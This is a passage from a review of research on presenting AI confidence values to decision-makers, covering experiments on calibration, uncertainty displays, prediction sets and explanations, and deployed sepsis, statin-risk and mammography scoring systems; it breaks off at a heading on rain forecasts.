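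Reporting a distorted number as a probability is also hard to defend as honest. Under this formula, a calibrated risk of 0.15 would be shown as 0.08. A doctor who treats above 0.10 and takes the number at face value would not treat that patient. The correction relies on one average curve, but people differ in how they perceive probabilities. The doctor may also pass the number on to the patient or use it in another calculation, where the distortion would remain uncorrected. If doctors respond too weakly to a calibrated value, the system could still report that value and recommend an action separately.

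### Learning that a model is overconfident

Deliberately distorting confidence values may also stop working once people have seen enough outcomes to learn what the values really mean. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this. They showed 200 people 50 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence value, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. The AI supposedly named the most common colour in a one-second animation of dots, but the colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence values meant. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after each judgment whether they had been correct.

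| AI's confidence values | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model:

log-odds that the participant gives the answer = b + w × log-odds that the AI states.

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to how far the result differed from what the participant expected. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, so participants perceived a stated 50% as 65% at first and as 13% by the end. With the underconfident AI, b rose from 0.57 to 2.5, and participants perceived a stated 50% as 92% by the end.

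The reversed scale, on which higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in this condition failed to exceed 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Their average sensitivity ended close to zero, which suggests that they had learned to ignore the values but not to interpret them in reverse.

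The experiment made learning unusually easy because the confidence values separated right answers from wrong ones so clearly that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Real miscalibration is often subtler. A doctor would need the outcomes of roughly 85 patients who received a confidence value of 0.90 to detect reliably that the value should be 0.80.

Li and Steyvers also point out that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all, as often happens in high-stakes work. A lender, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

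Doctors may learn poorly even when they see outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Participants saw the AI's classification of each patient and what happened after they gave or withheld a treatment. Such outcomes are harder to learn from than a message saying "correct" or "wrong", because a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered anyway. Participants also did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and the paper suggests they probably assumed it made no errors.

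People who work with several AI systems have to learn what each system's confidence means. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI partners. In part of each match, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence values and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

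When teams chose an answer because of its confidence value, however, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Different people had built the 16 AI systems, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. In one example, a system was 93% confident in the wrong chemical element while its partner was 87% confident in the right one. The 52.3% is based on few cases, because teams cited confidence in only 2.2% of the decisions. A researcher identified the teams' reasons from video recordings.

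Teams became better at choosing between AI partners that disagreed, picking the right answer 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later. They had watched the systems succeed and fail and had read their explanations, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from learning to interpret confidence values.

### Trust and decisions among clinicians

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine physicians review outlines that an AI had drawn around infected areas on spinal scans. Each physician reviewed 30 cases, half of them with a coloured map showing where the AI was uncertain. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among the least experienced physicians.

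Faster review is an advantage only if physicians don't miss more errors, but Duan and colleagues did not measure whether physicians accepted the good outlines and rejected the bad ones. They reported trust only as an average across all the cases, a third of which they had deliberately drawn from the AI's worst results. A map that helped physicians judge the outlines should have raised trust in some and lowered it in others. Physicians also rated the outlines as better when they had the map (3.7 against 3.4), although the researchers had divided the cases at random. The map may therefore have made the AI's work look better without making its errors easier to spot.

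In four of five cases where the AI had clearly failed, the map marked the area the AI got wrong. This is promising for the map, but the study does not report whether the physicians noticed those errors.

Greater trust is harmful when the advice is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested it, but 40.0% of the time when the AI was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.058), and their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy. The developers plan for later versions to show how certain the AI is.

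Other doctors trust AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that dermatologists who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Their final answers were right in 32% of these 1,953 cases, compared with 71% if they had always followed the AI.

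Even an exaggerated confidence value might have improved these dermatologists' results, as it did in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues. But a value that only made them trust the AI more would also have led them to give up some of the 487 correct answers they had kept. To gain from the AI without losing those answers, they would have needed confidence values that were clearly higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

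## Experiments on how confidence is presented

A system can show a doctor the same confidence value as "70%", as "likely", as seven filled dots out of ten, or as part of a list of possible diagnoses. Researchers compare these formats by giving people roughly the same information in different ways and recording what they believe or decide.

### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, assigns official numerical ranges to its probability words. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked members of the public what numbers these words stood for. The answers varied with participants' views on climate change and often fell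 outside the official ranges, even when participants could look the ranges up. In a later study with samples from 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that readers placed the words closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended values.

Misreading verbal probabilities can undo the benefit of calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 5% risk, and the report calls this "very unlikely". A doctor who takes the phrase to mean 20%, and who treats any risk above 10%, will treat the patient needlessly. Words also merge different values. "Likely" covers both 70% and 85%, so a clinic with a threshold of 80% cannot tell from the word whether the threshold has been met.

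Language models often express doubt in words, and small changes in wording can affect how much people rely on their answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which 404 people, some of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine, answered medical questions. The first-person hedge "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less likely to rely on wrong answers and made their final answers more accurate. An impersonal version of the hedge reduced reliance on wrong answers less.

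*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the confidence computed from the model. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

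### Frequencies and plots

A frequency format replaces "70%" with "70 out of 100 similar patients". *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested ways of presenting uncertainty in a skin-cancer task. Participants working alone were right in only 53% of cases, while the AI correctly classified 12 of the 15 lesions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the frequency format helped people adjust their reliance on the AI more appropriately and made them less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their first opinion. People and AI together still did not outperform the AI alone. Some improvement was possible, since more than half of the participants had correctly classified two of the three lesions that the AI got wrong.

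When a model predicts a quantity, such as a bus's arrival time, a plot can show the whole range of possibilities. A quantile dotplot divides the forecast into equally probable parts and draws one dot for each. With 50 dots, each dot stands for a 2% chance. If three dots lie before 8:10, someone who reaches the stop at 8:10 has a 6% chance of having missed the bus. Readers can find this probability by counting dots instead of judging the area under a curve.

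Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested such plots in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants repeatedly decided when to catch a bus, and their payments depended on their decisions. Some saw only a predicted arrival time, some a sentence about the uncertainty, and others one of several plots. The researchers scored each decision by its expected payoff, so a participant who took a foolish risk did not score higher for happening to catch the bus.

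With 50-dot plots, decisions earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with the predicted time alone. They were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in a participant's results, 4 points less than without any uncertainty information. A curve showing the probability that the bus would have arrived by each time worked nearly as well. Sentences did worse, and their effect depended on which probability they mentioned. A sentence such as "90% chance of arriving after 8:08" gives only one point of the forecast, so a passenger who needs a different one has to guess.

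Bus passengers get quick feedback and risk little, so the result may not carry over to hospitals. A dotplot also adds less when the question is whether a lesion is malignant, because the forecast is then a single probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that research on uncertainty displays often finds effects of only a few percentage points.

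Professionals can also misread familiar-looking displays. Rollwagen and colleagues built a prototype that forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent over the next 30 days. It showed a 95% prediction interval around each forecast, a range that should contain the actual number 95% of the time. Nurses and shift planners often misinterpreted the intervals, and the uncertainty information made them less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence would be an improvement if they had trusted the forecasts too much, but not if it came from misunderstanding the display.

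### Confidence from similar past cases

A system can also compute confidence from past cases that a user can inspect, which helps with the problem that users rarely know who else received the same value. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, propose the following method:

1. Keep a store of past cases whose correct answers are known, replacing old cases with new ones.
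2. Find the stored cases most similar to the current one.
3. Count how many of them support the system's current advice and how many contradict it.
4. Subtract the second count from the first and divide by the total.

Suppose a system advises "malignant", and 8 of the 10 most similar lesions were malignant. The confidence value is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because the scale runs from −1 to 1, 0.6 means that 80% of the similar lesions were malignant, not that the advice has a 60% chance of being right. More elaborate versions give closer matches more weight. If the two benign lesions were the closest matches and each counted three times as much as each malignant one, the value would be (8 − 6)/14 = 0.14.

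A doctor can check this value by looking at the ten lesions. If they come from much older patients or a different part of the body, the doctor has a specific reason to discount the value. This check depends on the doctor understanding how similarity is measured. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that images may need a similarity measure learned by a neural network, which would make the method less transparent.

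A confidence value counted as accurate if it was at or above zero when the advice was right and below zero when it was wrong. By this measure, the method was about as accurate as the models' own confidence scores in tests on heart disease and handwritten digits. It was 87% accurate in a system that warns ship operators when their vessel may drift off position. Because values of 0.1 and 0.9 count equally for correct advice, the tests provide little evidence about calibration.

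Van der Waa and colleagues interviewed ship operators about three ways of computing confidence: from similar cases, from a neural network's own output and by Platt scaling. The operators understood the method based on similar cases best and could reproduce its explanations most easily. Yet when they chose between descriptions of the methods, they preferred the neural network's output. They considered confidence hard to estimate in their work and expected a good method to be complicated. But when they saw explanations for realistic situations, they preferred those that referred to past cases.

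In a separate online survey, 40 people imagined a car advising them to turn on its self-driving mode. They preferred a general summary of past experience to the same summary with an example of the advice being wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias explains this preference, and they warn against leaving out failures just because people would rather not see them. Neither study measured whether the explanations improved decisions.

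*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested a related display with 14 physicians. The model sorted heartbeats into four types, and the display showed the most similar heartbeats from its training data. The model was right 98.3% of the time overall but only about 70% of the time for two rare types, so the overall accuracy would have badly misled a doctor looking at one of those. When physicians instead saw which features had influenced the model's prediction, they often found reasons to accept its mistakes. The similar heartbeats helped them judge whether the model's uncertainty came from an ambiguous recording or from having learned the wrong patterns. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, so the evidence comes mainly from their comments and behaviour.

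A larger experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to present an AI's reliability: overall accuracy, confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases. The researchers asked 272 people to predict whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 32 cases. The researchers chose its eight errors so that its stated reliability was misleadingly high in four and suitably low in the other four.

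To find "similar" people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the AI would be wrong. Participants saw the AI's accuracy, such as 82.5%, for everyone in the same leaf of the tree. The last two columns of the table compare the odds of following a wrong prediction with the odds among participants who saw only the prediction.

| Information shown | Participants' accuracy | Odds of following an error with high stated reliability | Odds of following an error with low stated reliability |
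|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Only the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases led to significantly better results than working without AI. The overall accuracy figure was the same for every prediction, so it couldn't help people decide which predictions to reject.

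Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, use this study to recommend that medical AI report its performance on similar past cases. They describe this information as especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The study's results don't support that description well. When the AI was confident but wrong, participants who saw its accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow it than those who saw only its prediction. They were somewhat less likely to follow it than those who saw a confidence score, but this difference was not significant.

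The two displays may have worked similarly because they were much alike. Participants saw a percentage for "similar individuals" but not the individuals themselves, so they couldn't check it any more than they could check an ordinary confidence score. The experiment supports giving people a figure that varies from case to case, but it doesn't test the main advantage of van der Waa and colleagues' method, which is that users can inspect the evidence.

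Another approach is to describe in advance where a model tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), the benefit varied by task. People who saw an AI's bird identifications did worse on two easily confused kinds of woodpecker than people with no AI, but describing the AI's weakness prevented this. For satellite images, descriptions did not improve overall accuracy.

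### Prediction sets

A prediction set replaces a single diagnosis and its confidence value with a list of possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction builds such lists from any model's output, using held-out cases. For each held-out case, the developer computes a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means the model gave the correct answer a low probability.

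Suppose a developer wants lists that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time and has 19 held-out lesions. The method takes the score at rank 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, counting from the lowest. If the three highest scores are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.93, the 18th is 0.80. The list for a new patient then includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

| Melanoma | Ordinary mole | Keratosis | Resulting list |
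|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Melanoma |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Melanoma, ordinary mole |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | All three |

The method works because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 old scores. In 18 of those places, it is no higher than the cut-off, so the list contains the right diagnosis with probability 18/20. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the lists may then be too long to be useful. The method requires that the new patient come from the same population as the held-out cases.

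The promised 90%, called coverage, is an average over patients and over possible sets of held-out cases. A hospital's actual coverage will usually lie between 74% and 99% with 19 held-out lesions, and between 88% and 92% with 1,000. Coverage can also differ between groups. If the lists contain the right answer for 95% of common lesions and 70% of rare ones, and a fifth of lesions are rare, the average is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe these lists as giving "personalized" uncertainty for each patient.

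People have benefited modestly from conformal lists in experiments. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that participants were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. The length of a conformal list also indicates how difficult the case is. In another paper the same year, Cresswell and colleagues found that conformal lists could help some groups more than others, and that requiring equal coverage for every group increased this disparity.

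Hullman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people labelled images with help from an AI, choosing from about 1,000 possible labels. The AI's lists of suggested labels helped most with images unlike its training data. Even for those images, accuracy was only 4 percentage points higher than when people saw a fixed number of top answers with their probabilities. Some participants formed their own opinion and then checked whether it was on the list, while others considered only the answers on the list.

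In an experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), people were more accurate when the system *required* them to choose from the list. The restriction keeps people from choosing answers that the model scores as implausible, but it guarantees a mistake whenever the list omits the right answer. With 90% coverage, even a perfect doctor could be right at most 90% of the time. Few hospitals would accept a system that stops doctors from recording a diagnosis they know is correct.

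### What should someone do with a list?

Hullman and colleagues argue that it is unclear how coverage relates to what decision-makers want. A doctor with a known treatment threshold can use a calibrated probability to decide what to do. A list of possible diagnoses does not show which are more likely, so a doctor who wants the best average result has no single best way to use it.

The following example adapts one of theirs. Before seeing the list, a doctor thinks that a lesion has a 1/2 chance of being a keratosis, a 1/3 chance of being an ordinary mole and a 1/6 chance of being a melanoma. The system, with 95% coverage, lists "ordinary mole, melanoma". The doctor could reasonably respond in several ways:

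- Keep the original odds between the two listed diagnoses and give them a total probability of 95%. Melanoma then has a probability of 0.32.
- Treat the listed diagnoses as equally likely, which gives melanoma a probability of 0.50.
- Ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst result across the list is least bad.

With a treatment threshold of 0.40, the first doctor would wait and the second would treat, although both saw the same list. The ideal response would use records of how often each diagnosis was correct when this list was shown, but a doctor with those records would no longer need the coverage figure.

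Hullman and colleagues also point out that hospitals keep doctors in charge partly because doctors may know things that the model doesn't, and that neither coverage nor calibration accounts for this knowledge. They recommend studying how people use lists before deciding which guarantee the lists should satisfy.

Defenders of prediction sets reply that some users don't want the best average result. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that a risk-averse user, who judges each option by its worst result across the set, needs no other information if the set is suitably designed. Simeone adds that any set with the required coverage gives the user a valid guarantee, though a set designed for the decision gives the strongest one.

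Hullman and colleagues accept that risk aversion may be reasonable in medicine, but the ordinary method can still produce dangerous lists. With the cut-off from the earlier example, a patient with a 0.81 probability of an ordinary mole and a 0.19 probability of melanoma gets a list containing only "ordinary mole". A doctor who treats the list as complete would wait, even if the clinic orders biopsies when the probability of melanoma is above 0.10. A list designed around the clinic's losses could include melanoma. But a guarantee that holds with 90% probability does not limit how bad the results can be in the remaining 10% of cases, which may be the ones a clinic fears most.

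*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) considers a user who cares about average loss but knows only that the lists have a certain coverage. It looks for the decisions and lists that give the lowest expected loss in the worst case consistent with that coverage. It also acknowledges that when calibrated probabilities are available, acting on them is best for a user who wants the lowest average loss. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which users and which information a designer should assume.

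### Numbers and written explanations

An explanation can accompany a confidence value or replace it. In *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2022) explained confidence by showing what would change it. In one example, an AI predicted with 91.5% confidence that a divorced or widowed person earned less than $50,000 a year. If the person had been married, the AI would have made the same prediction with 43.6% confidence.

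In experiments with 180 participants, these explanations improved people's understanding of the AI and their trust in it. Participants showed their understanding by picking which of three people the AI would be most confident about, not by judging whether the AI was right. "Confidence" here was the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, not the chance of being right. A confidence of 91.5% therefore meant that the AI gave the likelier answer a probability of about 96%, and 43.6% meant about 72%.

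*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with written explanations. In the revised version of the paper, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. They worked alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

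Students who saw the AI's probabilities for all the possible answers corrected 37.5% of its errors, compared with 16.2% for students who saw an explanation written by a language model. However, the differences between the forms of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and no form led to significantly higher accuracy than the AI's answer alone. The probabilities and explanations also came from different models, a network trained on such puzzles and Claude 3.7 Sonnet respectively, so the students may have faced different mistakes.

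Students did not fully use the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. They did this afterwards with the same students' answers and did not test the rule on a new group.

Written explanations did best on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The 80 students in this experiment again saw six right and four wrong AI answers.

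| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who read the language model's explanations were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Their advantage in accuracy was large and statistically significant. The evidence on correcting errors is less certain, because the paper reports identical test statistics for error correction and accuracy, and one set may be a mistake.

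Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. Poor calibration is another likely reason for the difference. On the LSAT questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so students who relied on those probabilities got little warning of errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations would work better than calibrated probabilities.

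Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In another of their experiments, 27 students solved puzzles in three stages. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

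### Uncertainty per answer, step or word

A long answer from a language model can contain some claims that are well supported and others that are guesses. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show uncertainty in more detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers written by GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Everyone saw the same answers, but the uncertainty display varied:

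- One group saw no uncertainty information.
- One group saw a single percentage for the whole answer.
- One group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- One group saw individual words shaded according to how uncertain the model had been when it chose them.

More detail about uncertainty did not make participants more careful. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those without uncertainty information. The increase was not clearly limited to the AI's correct answers. Participants who saw the diagram agreed no more often than those without uncertainty information, but they checked answers less. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%.

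Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups, and neither accuracy nor the time people took differed significantly. Showing either the diagram or a percentage for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers without making those answers more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. If it had successfully replaced checking, participants should have been at least as accurate with less effort, but they were not significantly faster.

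The displays also differed in what they measured. The model generated the percentages for whole answers and arguments as text, while the shading came from the probabilities of individual words. Those probabilities measure how likely the model was to choose a word, not whether a claim is true. Villavicencio and colleagues chose each method because current systems use it at that level of detail, and they did not select answers by how good the uncertainty estimates were. Their results therefore describe how people respond to displays that developers can build now. Testing the effect of detail alone would require confidence values that are equally well calibrated for whole answers, arguments and words.

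## Confidence values in deployed medical, weather and court systems

Hospitals, weather services and courts have acted on confidence values for years. Their records show how the values performed when the consequences were real, whereas volunteers in an experiment lose little by misreading them. Some systems give a probability, while others give a score that users can easily mistake for one.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

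Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software, released a model meant to warn hospitals of sepsis early. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

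The best-known test of the Epic Sepsis Model came from the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC (the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it) was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.50. The researchers also found the model poorly calibrated. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). For every 1,000 patients, that means about 180 flagged, about 23 of whom had sepsis, and about 47 missed cases.

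Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also catch fewer patients with sepsis, and the model already missed most of them at the low threshold. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers seem to have reported the same result less favourably, as 7% of the patients with sepsis.

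The two sides also disagreed about which patients had sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objects that the billing codes Epic used to identify cases are imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, mention the model's use of antibiotics as an input as another possible weakness. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards adds little.

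Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three studies, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

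In 2022 Epic released a second version, which health systems can train further on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it outperformed the first at all four. The table gives the score at which an alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

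| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If all four systems set their alerts this way, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three. A nurse who moved from one system to another might have to relearn what a score of 20 means. The Michigan and Oregon hospitals treat more complex patients, and more of their sepsis cases begin after the patient has left the emergency department, which seems to make the cases harder to predict. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet four out of five of its flagged patients did not have sepsis, because the condition was rarest there.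 Across the four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the second version from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta and colleagues report that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. When they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, and 0.06 and 0.07 under two other common definitions. Only 2.9% of the 198,494 visits involved sepsis even under the broadest definition, so a model that gave every patient a zero would have had a lower ECE, 0.029. The scores ranked patients much better than they estimated risk, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94 depending on the definition.

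### Heart risk and the decision to prescribe statins

For more than a decade, US doctors have used the pooled cohort equations to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and to decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The usual threshold has been 7.5%. According to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, the equations overestimate present-day risk by 40% to 80%, so a patient with a stated risk of 7.5% would have a true risk of about 4% to 5%. The error matters less for a patient with a stated risk of 25%, whose true risk of about 14% to 18% would still be well above the threshold.

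In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced replacement equations called PREVENT, developed from the records of more than 3 million US adults. They cover people aged 30 to 79 instead of 40 to 75, and they do not use race.

Estimates of how many treatment decisions this changes vary widely. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup and Risk Thresholds* applied both sets of equations to 50,123 primary-care patients. The average estimated risk was 7.5% with the old equations and 3.6% with PREVENT. Among the 36,430 patients not already taking statins, 78.2% fewer were eligible for them under PREVENT.

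*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* found a much smaller change among 6,098 people in a long-running heart study. It applied the 2026 guideline, which adopted PREVENT and revised the risk thresholds. Under the guideline, 16.4% of participants moved to a lower risk category and 13.1% to a higher one, and the share recommended a statin fell from 55.2% to 50.4%.

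The two studies covered different people, but the thresholds probably explain much of the difference. Doctors who were used to treating at a stated 7.5% were in effect treating at a true risk of 4% or 5%. If they keep the same threshold with a better calibrated model, they will treat far fewer people, even if they haven't changed their minds about when a statin is worthwhile. Over about ten years, 4.9% of the people who lost their recommendation under the 2026 guideline had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 6.0% of all participants, so they were not an especially low-risk group.

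### A score that decides how many radiologists look

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one that used an AI system called Transpara. The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also display marks around suspicious areas.

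The scale is designed so that about a tenth of examinations fall at each level. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, call it "calibrated" for this reason, which is a different meaning from agreement with observed frequency. They give these results for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Share with a cancer found |
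|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.02% |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 7.2% |

Radiologists found cancer in only about 1 in 5,000 women with scores of 1 to 7, so a score of 7 was far from a 70% chance of cancer. A score of 10 meant a chance of about 7%. The true rates may be somewhat higher, especially at low scores, because only one radiologist looked at those images and probably missed some cancers.

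A mammography score can help allocate radiologists' time well even if it is not a calibrated probability. A clinic that can give a second reading to a tenth of its examinations only needs to know which tenth is riskiest, and any rescaling that keeps the scores in order selects the same women. If a new X-ray machine raised every score, the clinic could move the cut-off until it again selected a tenth, without waiting to find out who had cancer. But a doctor deciding on a biopsy has to weigh the chance of cancer against the harm of the procedure, and a rank does not give that chance. The clinic also needs actual cancer rates to judge whether one radiologist is enough for the other nine-tenths.

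Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that 338 cancers were detected in the AI group and 262 in the other group, which was almost the same size. With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, and false positives did not increase significantly. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain this difference, but the result ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial required. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result.

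The trial compared two complete procedures, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score. The marks on the images may have helped, and so may an instruction to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues had hoped that seeing the score would make radiologists more willing to recall women at high risk and less willing to recall those at low risk. All the radiologists worked at one centre, and most were experienced.

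### Rain forecasts and the hurricane cone

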